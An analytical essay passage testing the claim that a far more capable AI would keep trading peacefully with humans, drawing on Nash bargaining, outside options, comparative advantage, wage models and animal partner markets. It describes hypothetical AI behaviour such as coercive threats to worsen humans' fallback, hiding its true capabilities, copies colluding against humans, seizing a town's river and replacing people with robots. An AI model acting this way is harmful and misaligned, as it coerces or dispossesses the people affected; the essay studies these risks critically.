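In general, the AI's incentive to cooperate rises only if *S* grows by more than the combined growth of *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>H</sub>, measured in dollars rather than percentages. If *S* grows by half, from 100 to 150, while the AI's disagreement payoff triples from 20 to 60, its gain still rises, from 30 to 35.

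Growing independence therefore doesn't always weaken an AI's incentive to cooperate. If an AI can produce a fraction *θ* of the total *S* alone, human help adds (1 − *θ*)*S*. The next table shows how large *S* must be for human help to keep adding 80, as in the first row of the previous table.

| Independence | Total needed for human help to add 80 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 100 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 90% | 800 |
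| 99% | 8,000 |
| 100% | No total is large enough |

An AI that does 99% of its work alone can have as much reason to deal with humans as one that does 20% alone, if it produces 80 times as much. If total output grew from 100 to 8,000, humans would get 50 in both cases, but their share would fall from half to 0.6%. If the AI did all of its work alone, however, it would gain nothing from human help, no matter how large the economy grew.

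Better human alternatives also reduce the AI's incentive to cooperate. Suppose the AI and the townspeople can make 100 together and split the gain from a deal equally, and the AI can make 60 alone. If a new crop raises what the townspeople can make alone from 20 to 35, their income under a deal rises from 30 to 37.5, while the AI's gain falls from 10 to 2.5. If the crop earned them more than 40, there would be no deal, but they would be better off without one. A policy that improves people's alternatives can therefore benefit them even if it reduces an AI's incentive to cooperate.

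### Threats

An AI can also improve its terms by making failure worse for the other side. Nash's 1950 theory excludes this because it covers only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to threats. The survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes how this works. Each party first commits itself to what it will do if talks fail. Those two threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain as before.

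Suppose an AI and humans are dividing a total of 100, and each side would get 20 without a deal. The gains from agreement are 60, and if the two sides split them equally, each gets 50. If the AI can threaten to leave the humans with nothing, the gains from agreement rise to 80. The AI then gets 60 and the humans get 40, although each side's gain from agreement has risen from 30 to 40.

After the AI's threat, both sides want the deal more than they did before, and the humans are worse off. The AI never has to carry out the threat, so the relationship would look like willing and peaceful cooperation to an outsider. A strong incentive to cooperate is therefore poor evidence that cooperation is good for people.

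A threat can be worth making even if carrying it out would hurt the side that makes it. The formula for the AI's payoff simplifies to (*S* + *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>H</sub>)/2, so the AI benefits from any threat that would lower the humans' disagreement payoff by more than its own. If leaving the humans with nothing would lower the AI's disagreement payoff by 5, the AI would still get 57.5 from an agreement instead of 50 by threatening it. The humans can make threats too. If each side could reduce the other's disagreement payoff from 20 to 0 without lowering its own, each would again get 50 from an agreement. Each would then gain 50 by agreeing instead of 30, because both would be left with nothing if talks failed.

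Binmore and colleagues stress in their survey that Nash's conclusions hold only if the parties are bound to carry out their threats. If talks have failed and carrying out a threat would lower the AI's payoff by 5, the AI no longer has a reason to do it, and the humans may disregard the threat. A party needs no such commitment when the harmful action benefits it anyway. The AI in the data-centre example takes the river water because it is useful for cooling, so the town can be sure that the AI would keep taking it without a deal.

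In Nash's model, a party does harm only if talks fail for good. Dasgupta and Maskin (2007), in *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, consider harm done during the talks. For example, a union might neglect a firm's machines, ruling out the deals management would like best, and management might switch to technology that rules out the union's favourites. In their model, each party in turn destroys a small part of what the two could achieve and makes an offer. The parties foresee where this would lead and agree in the first round, so they destroy very little. If both can destroy equally fast and are dividing money, they split it equally, as in Nash's solution. But if one side can destroy more in each round, the terms shift in its favour even though the disagreement point stays the same. So an AI would have an advantage that the disagreement payoffs don't capture if it could do damage faster than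 people can.

### When an alternative makes no difference

So far every improvement in the AI's alternatives has improved its terms, but there is a well-known objection to this. Suppose the AI and the town would split 100 equally, and the AI then finds a second town whose work would leave it with 40. If we treat 40 as the AI's disagreement payoff, the first town has to let it keep 60. But the first town could answer that an AI already getting 50 won't leave for 40.

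In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) worked out when this answer is right by modelling the haggling itself. Two parties take turns making offers until one accepts. Either impatience or the risk that something will end the talks pushes them to agree.

In the version with impatience, neither party earns anything during the talks, and a dollar in the next round is worth only *δ* dollars now, where *δ* is a little less than 1. Let *x* be the fraction of the total that the party making an offer can keep. The other party could refuse and make its own offer in the next round, keeping *x*, which is worth *δx* now. The first party therefore has to offer *δx* and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − *δx*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + *δ*). If *δ* is 0.9, the party that goes first keeps 52.6%. As the time between offers shrinks, *δ* approaches 1 and the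 split approaches half each.

Sometimes one party can refuse an offer and leave for an alternative. If the alternative is worth less than the share that party would get by staying, it doesn't affect the terms, because both sides know that leaving would be a mistake. If it is worth more, the other side has to match its value but doesn't have to exceed it. Economists call this the *outside option principle*.

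The table compares it with splitting the gains equally. The humans' alternative is worth 20 throughout, and the AI's gain is what it gets above the value of leaving.

| AI's alternative | AI and humans get, splitting the gains | AI's gain | AI and humans get, outside option principle | AI's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 and 50 | 30 | 50 and 50 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 and 40 | 20 | 50 and 50 | 10 |
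| 60 | 70 and 30 | 10 | 60 and 40 | 0 |
| 85 | No deal | – | No deal | – |

The outside option principle gives humans better terms, but it weakens premise 4 more. Each dollar added to the value of the AI's alternative reduces its gain from dealing with humans by a dollar instead of 50 cents. Once the alternative is worth more than $50, the AI is indifferent between staying and leaving. The humans can keep it by raising their offer each time its alternative improves, until that alternative is worth more than $80 and the humans would do better on their own.

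Which account applies depends on what the AI can do during the talks. It might have to end talks with the first town to hire a second, but it can run its robots while the talks continue, so it is in no hurry to settle. Binmore and colleagues' survey gives the example of a strike, where the right starting point is what the firm and the workers each receive while the strike lasts. If the robots produce 60 during the talks and the townspeople earn 20 from their farms, the formula for splitting the gains applies and the AI gets 70. If the 60 comes from a second town instead, and neither side earns anything during the talks, the AI gets only 60. An AI can therefore gain more in bargaining from being able to do the work itself than from a rival supplier that would leave it with the same income.

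Binmore and Eguia are surprised that economists who study wages still usually start from what each side would get by leaving, even though a model with repeated offers fits wage bargaining much better.

The outside option principle also depends on details of the talks. It assumes that the other side always gets one more chance to make an offer before a party leaves. The survey describes a variant, due to the economist Avner Shaked, in which a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, as in a market where traders make quick deals by telephone. A trader can then call an offer final, and there are some equilibria in which the other side believes this and others in which it doesn't. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party can benefit by changing its own.)

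Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, found a similar problem when a seller can choose between two buyers. Suppose the goods are worth 100 to one buyer and 60 to the other. Under the outside option principle, the first buyer gets them for 60. Abreu and Manea show that when the parties are very patient, any price from 50 to 100 is possible in equilibrium, and that the sale can also be inefficiently delayed or go to the wrong buyer. They recover the principle by adding restrictions, such as ruling out a seller who approaches a buyer hoping the talks will fail. An AI with two possible suppliers might therefore get much better terms than the principle suggests, depending on what each side expects the others to do.

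### How people bargain in the laboratory

In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested two predictions about how outside options affect a bargain. The first was that each bargainer would get the value of leaving plus a share of the remaining gains. The second was that an outside option would affect the deal only if a bargainer would otherwise leave. The second prediction performed better than the first, which supports the view that people largely ignore a threat to leave for something worse.

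Later experiments tested alternatives that people receive automatically if they fail to agree. Nobody has to choose to leave, so theory predicts that even small alternatives will affect the terms. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had people bargain with a series of opponents while varying what each would get without a deal (the disagreement payoff). Both sides knew all the amounts. People responded to the changes only about half as much as predicted. In the earlier example, if the stronger party's disagreement payoff rose from 20 to 60, its income would rise by about 10 instead of the predicted 20.

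In their 2017 experiment, Anbarci and Feltovich looked for conditions under which people use their full bargaining power. Participants earned their disagreement payoffs by doing a repetitive task, which might make them feel more entitled to use those payoffs in bargaining. About a quarter of the time, one person's disagreement payoff was more than half the money available, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than with no deal. In some pairs, both people made a single demand at the same time, and got only their disagreement payoffs if the demands added up to more than the money available. Other pairs could exchange as many proposals as they liked until time ran out.

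People responded least to their disagreement payoffs (what each side gets without a deal) when each side made a single demand and an equal split was still worthwhile for both. Demanding half is a safe, obvious choice when mismatched demands would ruin the deal. People responded more when they could exchange proposals, and more when one side's disagreement payoff was above half of the total. They exploited their position about as fully as theory predicts only when both conditions held.

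The habit of splitting things equally can be very strong in person. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment in which Hoffman and Spitzer had people bargain face to face and sign a record of their agreement together. One person in each pair could have taken roughly 80% of the money without a deal, yet many agreed to take half.

This habit protects weaker parties, but mostly when the stronger party would not lose by following it. Among people bargaining freely, it no longer made much difference when one party could produce most of the total alone, and an AI that could do so would be in the same position. An AI also might not share the habit. In de Melo and colleagues' experiments, the language models that defected against an extortionate partner did seem to reject unequal terms. But that would help humans only if an AI also rejected terms that were worse for them, which none of these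 experiments tested.

### Secrets, promises and divided sides

Nash assumed that each party knows exactly what the other wants, but humans may have a poor idea of what an AI could do without them. Suppose the two can make 100 together, the humans can make 20 alone, and they believe the AI can make 40 alone when it can really make 70. They would offer the AI 60 of the 100. It would refuse, even though both would benefit from a deal that gave the AI 75 and the humans 25. The AI could tell them the truth, but they would have reason to doubt it, because an AI that could make only 40 would also benefit from claiming 70.

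A better alternative can even harm the party that has it when the other party has hidden information. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* considers a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values the goods. A buyer who values them little can signal this by delaying. If the seller can give up and sell on the open market, such a buyer can't risk waiting as long, so delay becomes a less convincing signal. Buyers who value the goods highly are then less willing to accept the seller's price at once, and the seller ends up with less. Better alternatives may therefore fail to improve an AI's terms when it is unsure what humans would accept.

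The theory assumes that the parties will keep their deal, which is doubtful when one of them is growing stronger. It also assumes that they bargain equally well, whereas Mohseni allows for an AI that gets more than half the gains through patience and speed.

Finally, the theory treats humans as one party and the AI as another. Suppose instead that two towns could each do all the work, and that each could earn 20 from farming. If one town asked for 50, the other could offer to do the work for 45, and they would keep undercutting each other until the fee was close to 20. The fee falls because the AI can turn to the other town, even though neither town's disagreement payoff has changed.

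How much an AI gains from having better alternatives depends on how it negotiates. As Binmore and Eguia explain, an employer that bargains with workers one at a time can't make full use of the threat to replace one of them, because it would then face the same negotiation with the next. An employer that can make offers to all of them at once is in effect running an auction. An AI that could hold thousands of conversations at the same time could easily do this.

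Competition among AIs would have the opposite effect. If two AIs each made 100 with the town's help and 20 without it, and the town could work for only one of them, they would bid the fee up to nearly 80. But two copies of the same system might agree not to bid against each other.

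## Whether comparative advantage keeps humans worth trading with

Bargaining theory describes how two parties might divide the gains from a deal, but it assumes there are gains to divide. Premise 2 of the argument for a cooperative superintelligence is that trade with humans will always produce gains, because humans will always have something worth trading for. The usual support for this premise is *comparative advantage*, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. He showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is worse at making everything.

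### Hamburgers and cat videos

The online essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* applies the idea to AI. Suppose you can make either a hamburger or a cat video with 10,000 joules of energy, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI has an *absolute advantage* in both, meaning that it needs less energy to make either one. But the AI gives up four hamburgers for each video it makes, while you give up only one, so you have the comparative advantage in videos.

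If you make a video and trade it to the AI for two hamburgers, you get the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000. The AI gets the video for the 10 joules it spent making the hamburgers, instead of 20. Any price between one and four hamburgers for the video would leave both of you better off.

These gains remain no matter how efficient the AI becomes, as long as it improves equally at both tasks. In the table, the AI always trades two hamburgers for a video.

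| AI's cost of a hamburger and a video | AI's saving on each video it buys | That saving in hamburgers | Videos it could make with your 10,000 joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 20 joules | 10 joules | 2 | 500 |
| 0.5 and 2 joules | 1 joule | 2 | 5,000 |
| 0.05 and 0.2 joules | 0.1 joules | 2 | 50,000 |

Comparative advantage therefore supports premise 2, but it gives less support to premise 4, the claim that the advantage of trading doesn't shrink as the AI's capability grows. The AI's gain from each trade stays at two hamburgers, while the number of videos it could make with your energy grows a hundredfold.

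The table also leaves out the energy the AI would use to trade with you, for example to explain which video it wants. If that took 1 joule per video, the AI would still save 9 joules in the first row, but it would save nothing in the second and lose energy in the third. Trade would continue only if the energy needed to deal with you fell along with the AI's other energy use.

### What the theorem leaves out

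Ricardo compared trading with not trading. An AI could also take a person's energy and use it to make 500 videos instead of buying one video from them. Whether that would be worth the fight depends on much more than productivity, but comparative advantage doesn't protect people against it.

Countries trade peacefully with weaker neighbours partly for reasons that may not apply between AI and humans. As *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* points out, hardly any country is better than another at everything, let alone hundreds of times better. Much of a country's value also lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would have to win over or rebuild.

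Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. A person needs roughly 10 million joules of food a day. Suppose you use that much energy to make 1,000 videos, and the AI pays you in energy rather than hamburgers, since its hamburgers take far less energy to make than a real hamburger contains. The AI could have made 500,000 videos with your 10 million joules, or your 1,000 videos with 20,000 joules. It would therefore pay you at most 20,000 joules, or 0.2% of what you need to eat.

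You can starve without losing your comparative advantage if you have to buy food from someone who could sell the same energy to the AI. If you own a farm that feeds you, the income from selling videos to the AI is a small bonus.

Something similar happened to Britain's working horses, whose numbers fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million in 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark observed that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

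Some defenders of human labour accept that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough to eat. When a reader raised this objection to *AGI will not make labor worthless*, its author agreed and called the case for good wages plausible and supported by history, but not a mathematical deduction. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 reply to a more optimistic essay by Oks, adds that workers could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks and earn a fraction of their current wages.

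### Scarce computing and scarce energy

J. Storrs Hall argued in 2007 that AIs would still gain from trading with people even if the AIs were far more productive. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes his view as being that powerful AIs would behave ethically to get those gains.

The economics writer Noah Smith has since made a more careful version of the argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He assumes that AI will be better than people at every task, and argues that people could still have well-paid jobs because computing power will always be limited. Similarly, a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because his time is worth more spent on deals.

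In Smith's main example, a gigaflop of computing can provide a doctor's appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. But the same gigaflop could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, so the human should see the patient.

Smith expects people in this future to be so rich that they might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. But in his example, the price of computing limits what a human doctor can charge. Suppose a fifth of a gigaflop provides an equally useful appointment. At $2,000 a gigaflop, that appointment costs $400, so nobody who only wants good medical care will pay a human more, however rich they are. For the human to earn $2,000, a gigaflop would have to rise to $10,000. Smith does think computing will keep getting more valuable as AI produces more wealth, no matter how much computing there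 is.

Smith makes an exception for energy, which people need to live, unlike computing power, and which AI also needs. If the owners of AI could turn more energy directly into more computing, they might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. He says horses lost this kind of competition when people found better uses for the city land and labor used to keep them. He also notes that growing cash crops for distant buyers may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

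Smith gives two reasons to doubt that this will happen with AI. Governments would probably step in, and energy is not the main limit on computing, since chips are very hard to make and the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. But when he republished the essay in 2026, he put more weight on the exception. He stressed that he had called the good outcome possible, not certain, and he favoured laws to stop data centres from using too much of the energy and land that people need.

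Such laws would protect people because people have power over AI, not because their work is valuable. Smith also assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits. He lists AI gaining ownership of itself among his worries, and that is the relevant case for an AI that pursues its own goals.

### Wages set by the cost of a replacement

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where wages would settle if AI could do all economically valuable work and the supply of computing kept growing. He calls such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI needs a certain amount of computing to replace an hour of each kind of human work.

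He separates *bottleneck* work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't have to. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while live entertainment may be supplementary. His main result is that AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too.

Although Ricardo's theory suggests that AI and humans should specialise, it also allows AI to make the same goods as humans if its capacity is large enough. In his slides, Restrepo imagines that AI makes all the bread and humans make all the wine. As computing grows, bread becomes more plentiful while the supply of wine stays the same. Eventually another loaf is worth so little compared with another bottle that some of the computing is better used to make wine. In Ricardo's theory, a country much larger than its trading partner can make both goods, and its costs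 then determine their relative price.

Suppose that all work is a bottleneck and that everyone has the same skill. Total output in the long run is then

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *cH*)

where *Q* is the amount of computing, *H* is the number of hours people work, *c* is the computing needed to replace one hour, and *A* is what each unit of computing produces. An extra hour of work adds *Ac* to output, so in a competitive market the wage is *Ac*. If replacing an hour takes 5 units of computing and each unit produces $4, the wage is $20. With 95 units of computing for every hour of human work, people produce 5% of total output. With 9,995 units, they produce 0.05%, and the wage is still $20.

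The share could fall much further. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that the economy's computers might eventually perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Even ten billion brains at the top of that range would add only one part in 10<sup>26</sup> to that total. Supplementary work left to people wouldn't keep the share from falling, because AI would take over any of it that paid more than the cost of having AI do it.

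Smith is therefore right that human work keeps some value, but in this model wages and the value of computing settle at fixed levels instead of rising forever. If AI became twice as efficient at everything, replacing an hour of human work would take half as much computing, but each unit of computing would produce twice as much, so the wage wouldn't change. This matches the hamburger example, where the gain from a trade stayed at two hamburgers. If AI improved only at the work people do best, the wage would fall.

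The formula also bears on premise 4. If one AI owned all the computing power, human work would add *AcH* to its output however large *Q* became, so the total value of human help wouldn't shrink even as the AI's independence approached 100%. But at the competitive wage, people would receive all of *AcH*, so the AI would gain from hiring them only if they accepted less.

### Better off than when?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than they did before AGI. If they did, some could move to a zone without AI, work as before, and earn their old wages. But he compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing at all, and today's workers already benefit from a good deal of automation.

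*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which machines take over tasks in order, starting with the easiest to automate. Wages rise at first, because machines do more of the work and what people still do becomes more valuable. But as machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the few that remain. Eventually labour is no longer scarcer than machinery, and a worker earns only as much as a machine that does the same work.

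In one of their examples, the economy has ten times as much machinery as labour. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon fall by about 85%, reaching their lowest point when machines can do 91%. That lowest wage is the same as it would be with no automation. Workers could therefore lose most of what they earn at the peak without violating Restrepo's guarantee. The example also shows why a long history of rising wages is weak evidence about what would happen near full automation.

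In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also doubt that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that materials such as rare earth minerals could remain scarce. Korinek and Suh find that such scarcity makes the fall in wages worse. Restrepo grants that people in a zone without AI would then have to compete with the AI economy for these materials, but replies that people own land and minerals as well as their labour, so their combined income would still rise. That depends on people keeping what they own, and the town in the data-centre example failed to keep its river.

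Korinek and Suh find more hopeful cases, in which wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too hard for machines, or if society keeps enough jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for humans. But an AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to keep jobs for them. The end state may also be a long way off, because the supply of computing may grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues point out that processor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013.

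### Replacing the trading partner

Ricardo's theory takes the trading partners as given, so it doesn't consider whether England could turn Portugal into a second England instead of buying its wine. An AI might be able to replace its trading partners by removing people and using their land and energy for robots or more copies of itself. People do much the same when they clear a productive forest to build houses. On these terms, people would be worth keeping only if they produced more for the AI than it could get from any other use of the same resources, and in the video example they produce 500 times less.

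Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a similar conclusion with a formal model. An agent divides its resources among several regions of the universe, and its actions in each region can use up resources or produce new ones. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in the region where people live, but has a plan there that would produce at least as many resources as it uses, as solar panels eventually generate the energy it took to make them. If the agent can start the plan with resources it isn't using elsewhere, the plan never leaves it worse off, and any extra resources may help it reach its goals in other regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such agents will trade only as long as trade gains them more than taking resources by force or other means.

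The model has only one decision-maker, so human resistance can appear only as an increase in the resources a plan requires. We therefore can't use it to determine how many resources force would require.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that this comparison gets the reason wrong, because ants could do plenty of useful jobs, such as cleaning pipes, finding leaks and chasing away other insects. Grace guesses that a colony of a million ants would work for about $5 worth of sugar a day. A colony can strip about 70 grams of meat a day from a carcass, and she estimates that a small cafeteria's floor has about 50 grams of crumbs on it. Ants could therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

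She argues that the main obstacle to trading with ants is communication, though ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. AI can already talk to people, so communication won't stop the two from trading.

Grace's argument is a good reply to the claim that a large enough gap in power makes trade pointless, but it is less reassuring about what humans could sell. She acknowledges that ants can do things people can't, while AI may eventually do everything people can, and she wonders whether AI will want to trade with ants for longer than with us. If people could make cheap robots the size of ants, they might have little reason to hire ants, even ones that could talk.

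A shared language may not be enough for trade. Even if people could talk to ants, they might struggle to explain to an ant spy what was worth reporting, and a superintelligence might have the same trouble with people. Grace replies that trade doesn't require many shared concepts, since both sides would benefit if people could just tell ants to leave the house or be killed.

That may be true, but the deal is very different from cleaning a cafeteria. The ants gain only because people would otherwise kill them, and they would be even better off if the house had never been there. An AI could make many deals like this with humans without the relationship being a mutualism.

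The economists Benzell and Fradkin suggest in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* that one might read Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the case for keeping the ants. By his formula, ants that could follow instructions would earn a wage, but no more than the cost of the computing they saved.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Some of these disagreements are about different kinds of AI. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that people still have a role alongside today's language models because human work is limited by time and AI by computing power. People also remain better than these models at some tasks, but that absolute advantage can disappear as AI improves.

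The same confusion appeared in an exchange about an online tool by Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. The tool divides work between a group of humans and a group of AIs that are better at everything, and shows that the humans still have something useful to do. Critics objected that the number of AIs wouldn't stay fixed, and that the tool had humans making crafts and giving one another therapy, which an AI has no use for. Others replied that Krier was talking about AGI, not superintelligence. Krier told a critic that he didn't think comparative advantage alone would make AI turn out well.

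*On comparative advantage and AGI* defends comparative advantage as correctly showing how humans and AIs could produce the most between them. But it raises the question of how people who own no capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labour. An AI that doesn't care about people would also maximise what it gets for itself rather than what the two groups produce together, and would count whatever humans consume as a loss.

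Restrepo's results are also about AGI, which he distinguishes from a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He assumes that AI systems own nothing and break no laws, that people own the computing power, and that markets pay everyone what their work adds. If AI stays near human level, those assumptions are reasonable, computing power is scarce, and AI still needs people to build and repair its machines. Premise 2 is then probably true, and the main dangers are low wages and unequal ownership.

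A superintelligence might be able to build its own chip factories and power stations. It could then solve the bottlenecks that Smith relies on to keep computing scarce, and it would compete with people for energy and land, which is the exception he makes to his own argument. People might still be able to do useful work for it, but it would have other ways to get that work done, and keeping them alive would use resources it could put to other purposes.

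Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that even very bad people mostly behave acceptably because it is in their interest. She thinks incentives could also lead an AI with somewhat different values to behave acceptably, but that this probably works for a smaller range of values when agents are more capable.

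## What other species do when one partner's alternatives improve

Premise 4 is the claim that the advantage of trading with humans doesn't shrink as an AI's capability grows. One way to test it is to follow a single relationship while one partner's alternatives improve, as biologists have done with wasps, monkeys and clover. Counting the species that live in peace can't test the premise.

Relationships between species are a useful guide because the partners usually don't care about each other. A clover plant doesn't care about the bacteria in its roots, so the two keep exchanging sugar for nitrogen because both gain. An *exchange mutualism* is a mutualism that would hold even if the stronger partner did not care about the weaker one. The hopeful view predicts this kind of relationship between a superintelligence and humans.

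Biologists measure these gains in *fitness*, roughly the number of surviving offspring an organism leaves. Fitness is not the same as welfare, and the difference matters a great deal for farm animals.

### Markets without money

Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein set out biological market theory in two papers, published in 1994 and 1995. A *biological market* is trade between organisms in which at least one side can choose among partners, so supply and demand affect the terms of the exchange.

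In *How do biological markets compare to the markets of economics?*, Noë (2016) describes how a biological market works. The traders belong to classes that offer different things, such as plants with nectar and insects that carry pollen. At least one class exercises *partner choice*: its members pick, keep or leave partners according to what they offer. Members of the other class then have to compete with one another by offering more or accepting less. The terms shift with supply and demand, though Noë doubts that anyone could predict them exactly.

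Older theories of cooperation mostly assumed that two partners were stuck with each other. Their standard model was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can respond to cheating only by cheating back or refusing to cooperate. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, argue that almost half a century of research has produced few convincing cases of animals cooperating because of the threat of such retaliation. Most animals can look for another partner. Leaving a cheat also punishes it, so partner choice can deter cheating as retaliation would, even when the animal that leaves only wants a better deal.

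Hammerstein and Noë give the example of buying a basket of cherries from a farmer. Both sides gain, but we still refuse if we have a better outside option, either another farmer's offer or cherries we can easily pick ourselves.

Searching for another partner takes time and energy and may expose an animal to predators. If the search is too demanding or dangerous for both partners, they are stuck with each other, and the older models apply.

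Animals have no courts to enforce agreements, so an exchange between them lasts only if each partner does better by continuing than by cheating. An AI too powerful for anyone to police would be in a similar position.

Biological market theory deliberately leaves out force. On his website *Biological Markets* (2023), Noë excludes taking goods by force or threat and eliminating competitors, and writes that these need different models. He compares force to robbery in human markets, which restricts trade but doesn't explain prices. Evidence for the theory can therefore show how the terms of trade change between partners who trade, but not whether a stronger partner will trade at all.

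*Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) cites a review of animal societies which found that coercion is a more important source of cooperation than reciprocal favours. The paper also explains that fights become deadly when winning now is worth far more than anything the loser could expect later. New honeybee queens, for instance, fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony.

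Sometimes one party uses force first and an exchange follows. Hammerstein and Noë describe a crustacean, *Cymothoa exigua*, that enters a fish's mouth and makes its tongue waste away. It then attaches to the stump and serves as a replacement tongue while it feeds on the fish. Once the tongue has gone, the fish does better with the parasite than without it, but it would have been better off if the parasite had never arrived. The same is true of a town that sells its labour to a data centre that took its river.

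### Wasps with somewhere else to go

The most direct experiment on alternatives involves the paper wasp *Polistes dominula*. In early spring, females in southern Spain start nests along cactus hedges, usually in groups of fewer than ten. One dominant female lays most or all of the eggs, while the others, her subordinates, help build the nest and fetch food for her young. Many subordinates are her sisters, but a significant fraction are unrelated to her. A subordinate may lay a few eggs of her own, and she may inherit the nest if the dominant dies. But foraging shortens her life, so it suits her to forage less than would suit the dominant.

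Grinsted and Field (2017), in *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps*, changed the alternatives around a nest without changing the nest. They divided the hedges into nine sections and watched 43 nests. In three sections, they left the neighbouring nests alone. In another three, they removed neighbouring nests and all their wasps, which freed places to build. In the last three, they removed neighbouring nests but released one wasp from each, so that a subordinate could find both a place to build and a partner.

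| Change to the neighbouring nests | Nests watched | New nests built in those sections | Subordinates' foraging compared with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 1 | – |
| Nests and wasps removed | 14 | 1 | Slightly lower, possibly by chance (*p* = 0.23) |
| Nests removed, one wasp from each released | 15 | 9 | Lower (*p* = 0.001) |

Foraging here means the proportion of daytime checks in which a subordinate was away from the nest. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. Given its *p*-value, the drop in the last row was probably real, but the *p*-value doesn't measure the size of the drop.

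Subordinates with more alternatives therefore did less work. Grinsted and Field think the dominants had to put up with this or risk losing their helpers. The nests in the last row also brought in fewer balls of food, which counts against another possible explanation, that food was easier to find when there were fewer nests nearby. Easier hunting would have let them bring in as many balls with less effort.

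Free building sites made little difference without free partners. This may be because a wasp nesting alone is likely to fail, as more than 90% of solitary nests at the study site did. The result also fits the outside option principle from bargaining theory, which holds that an alternative worse than the present deal doesn't improve a party's terms. But the experiment could have missed a small effect, because in one of the three sections meant to have free sites only, many nests had already failed and Grinsted and Field removed just two.

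A companion study, *Biological markets in cooperative breeders* (2017), measured how good the alternatives were. The researchers waited until a wasp joined a group, removed the nest and all its other residents, and released the newcomer. They later found 25 of the 32 newcomers on a second nest, and only one had definitely started a nest alone. Six of the 21 whose fate they could follow became the dominant breeder on the second nest, compared with two of 14 newcomers that had stayed on their first. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the second nest was a worse choice. Newcomers reached a similar rank there and had about as many sisters with them.

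Models that treat nesting alone as a subordinate wasp's only alternative overestimate how much work she will accept. Dominants had less choice, since too few other wasps arrived to replace the newcomers that Grinsted and Field removed from 16 nests.

In this experiment, the weaker party got better terms when its alternatives improved. The subordinates could find other nests, while the dominants couldn't easily find other helpers. Both conditions would be reversed if an AI could replace its human workers and they had nowhere else to go.

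### Fish that can leave and monkeys that can't be replaced

On coral reefs, a small fish called the cleaner wrasse eats parasites off the skin of other fish, known as its clients. It prefers to eat the mucus that protects their skin, and a client often jolts when the cleaner takes a bite of it. Some clients can reach only one cleaner, while others travel further and can visit several.

Noë reports that when a client with a choice of cleaners and a client without one arrive at the same moment, the cleaner always serves the one with a choice first. Clients with a choice tend to be bigger, so they may be served first because they carry more food. But they also get longer cleaning and fewer bites than clients of the same size that can't go elsewhere. Bshary and Grutter (2002), in *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force*, add that clients with a choice usually don't queue,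 and don't come back if a cleaner ignores them, while clients with only one cleaner do queue or return.

A weak partner can also get better terms when it offers something scarce. Fruteau and colleagues (2009, *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers*) studied two groups of wild vervet monkeys in South Africa. Vervets groom one another, and low-ranking females normally give much more grooming than they receive. In each group, the researchers trained one low-ranking female to open a box of apple pieces that everyone could eat. The others soon groomed her far more relative to how much she groomed them.

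The researchers then trained a second low-ranking female in each group to open another box. The first female's advantage fell roughly halfway back to its starting level. She could still open her box, but she was no longer the only supplier. Competition may not explain the whole fall, because Yong (2009) reports in *Monkeynomics* that the researchers divided the apple between the two boxes, so the first female was also providing less.

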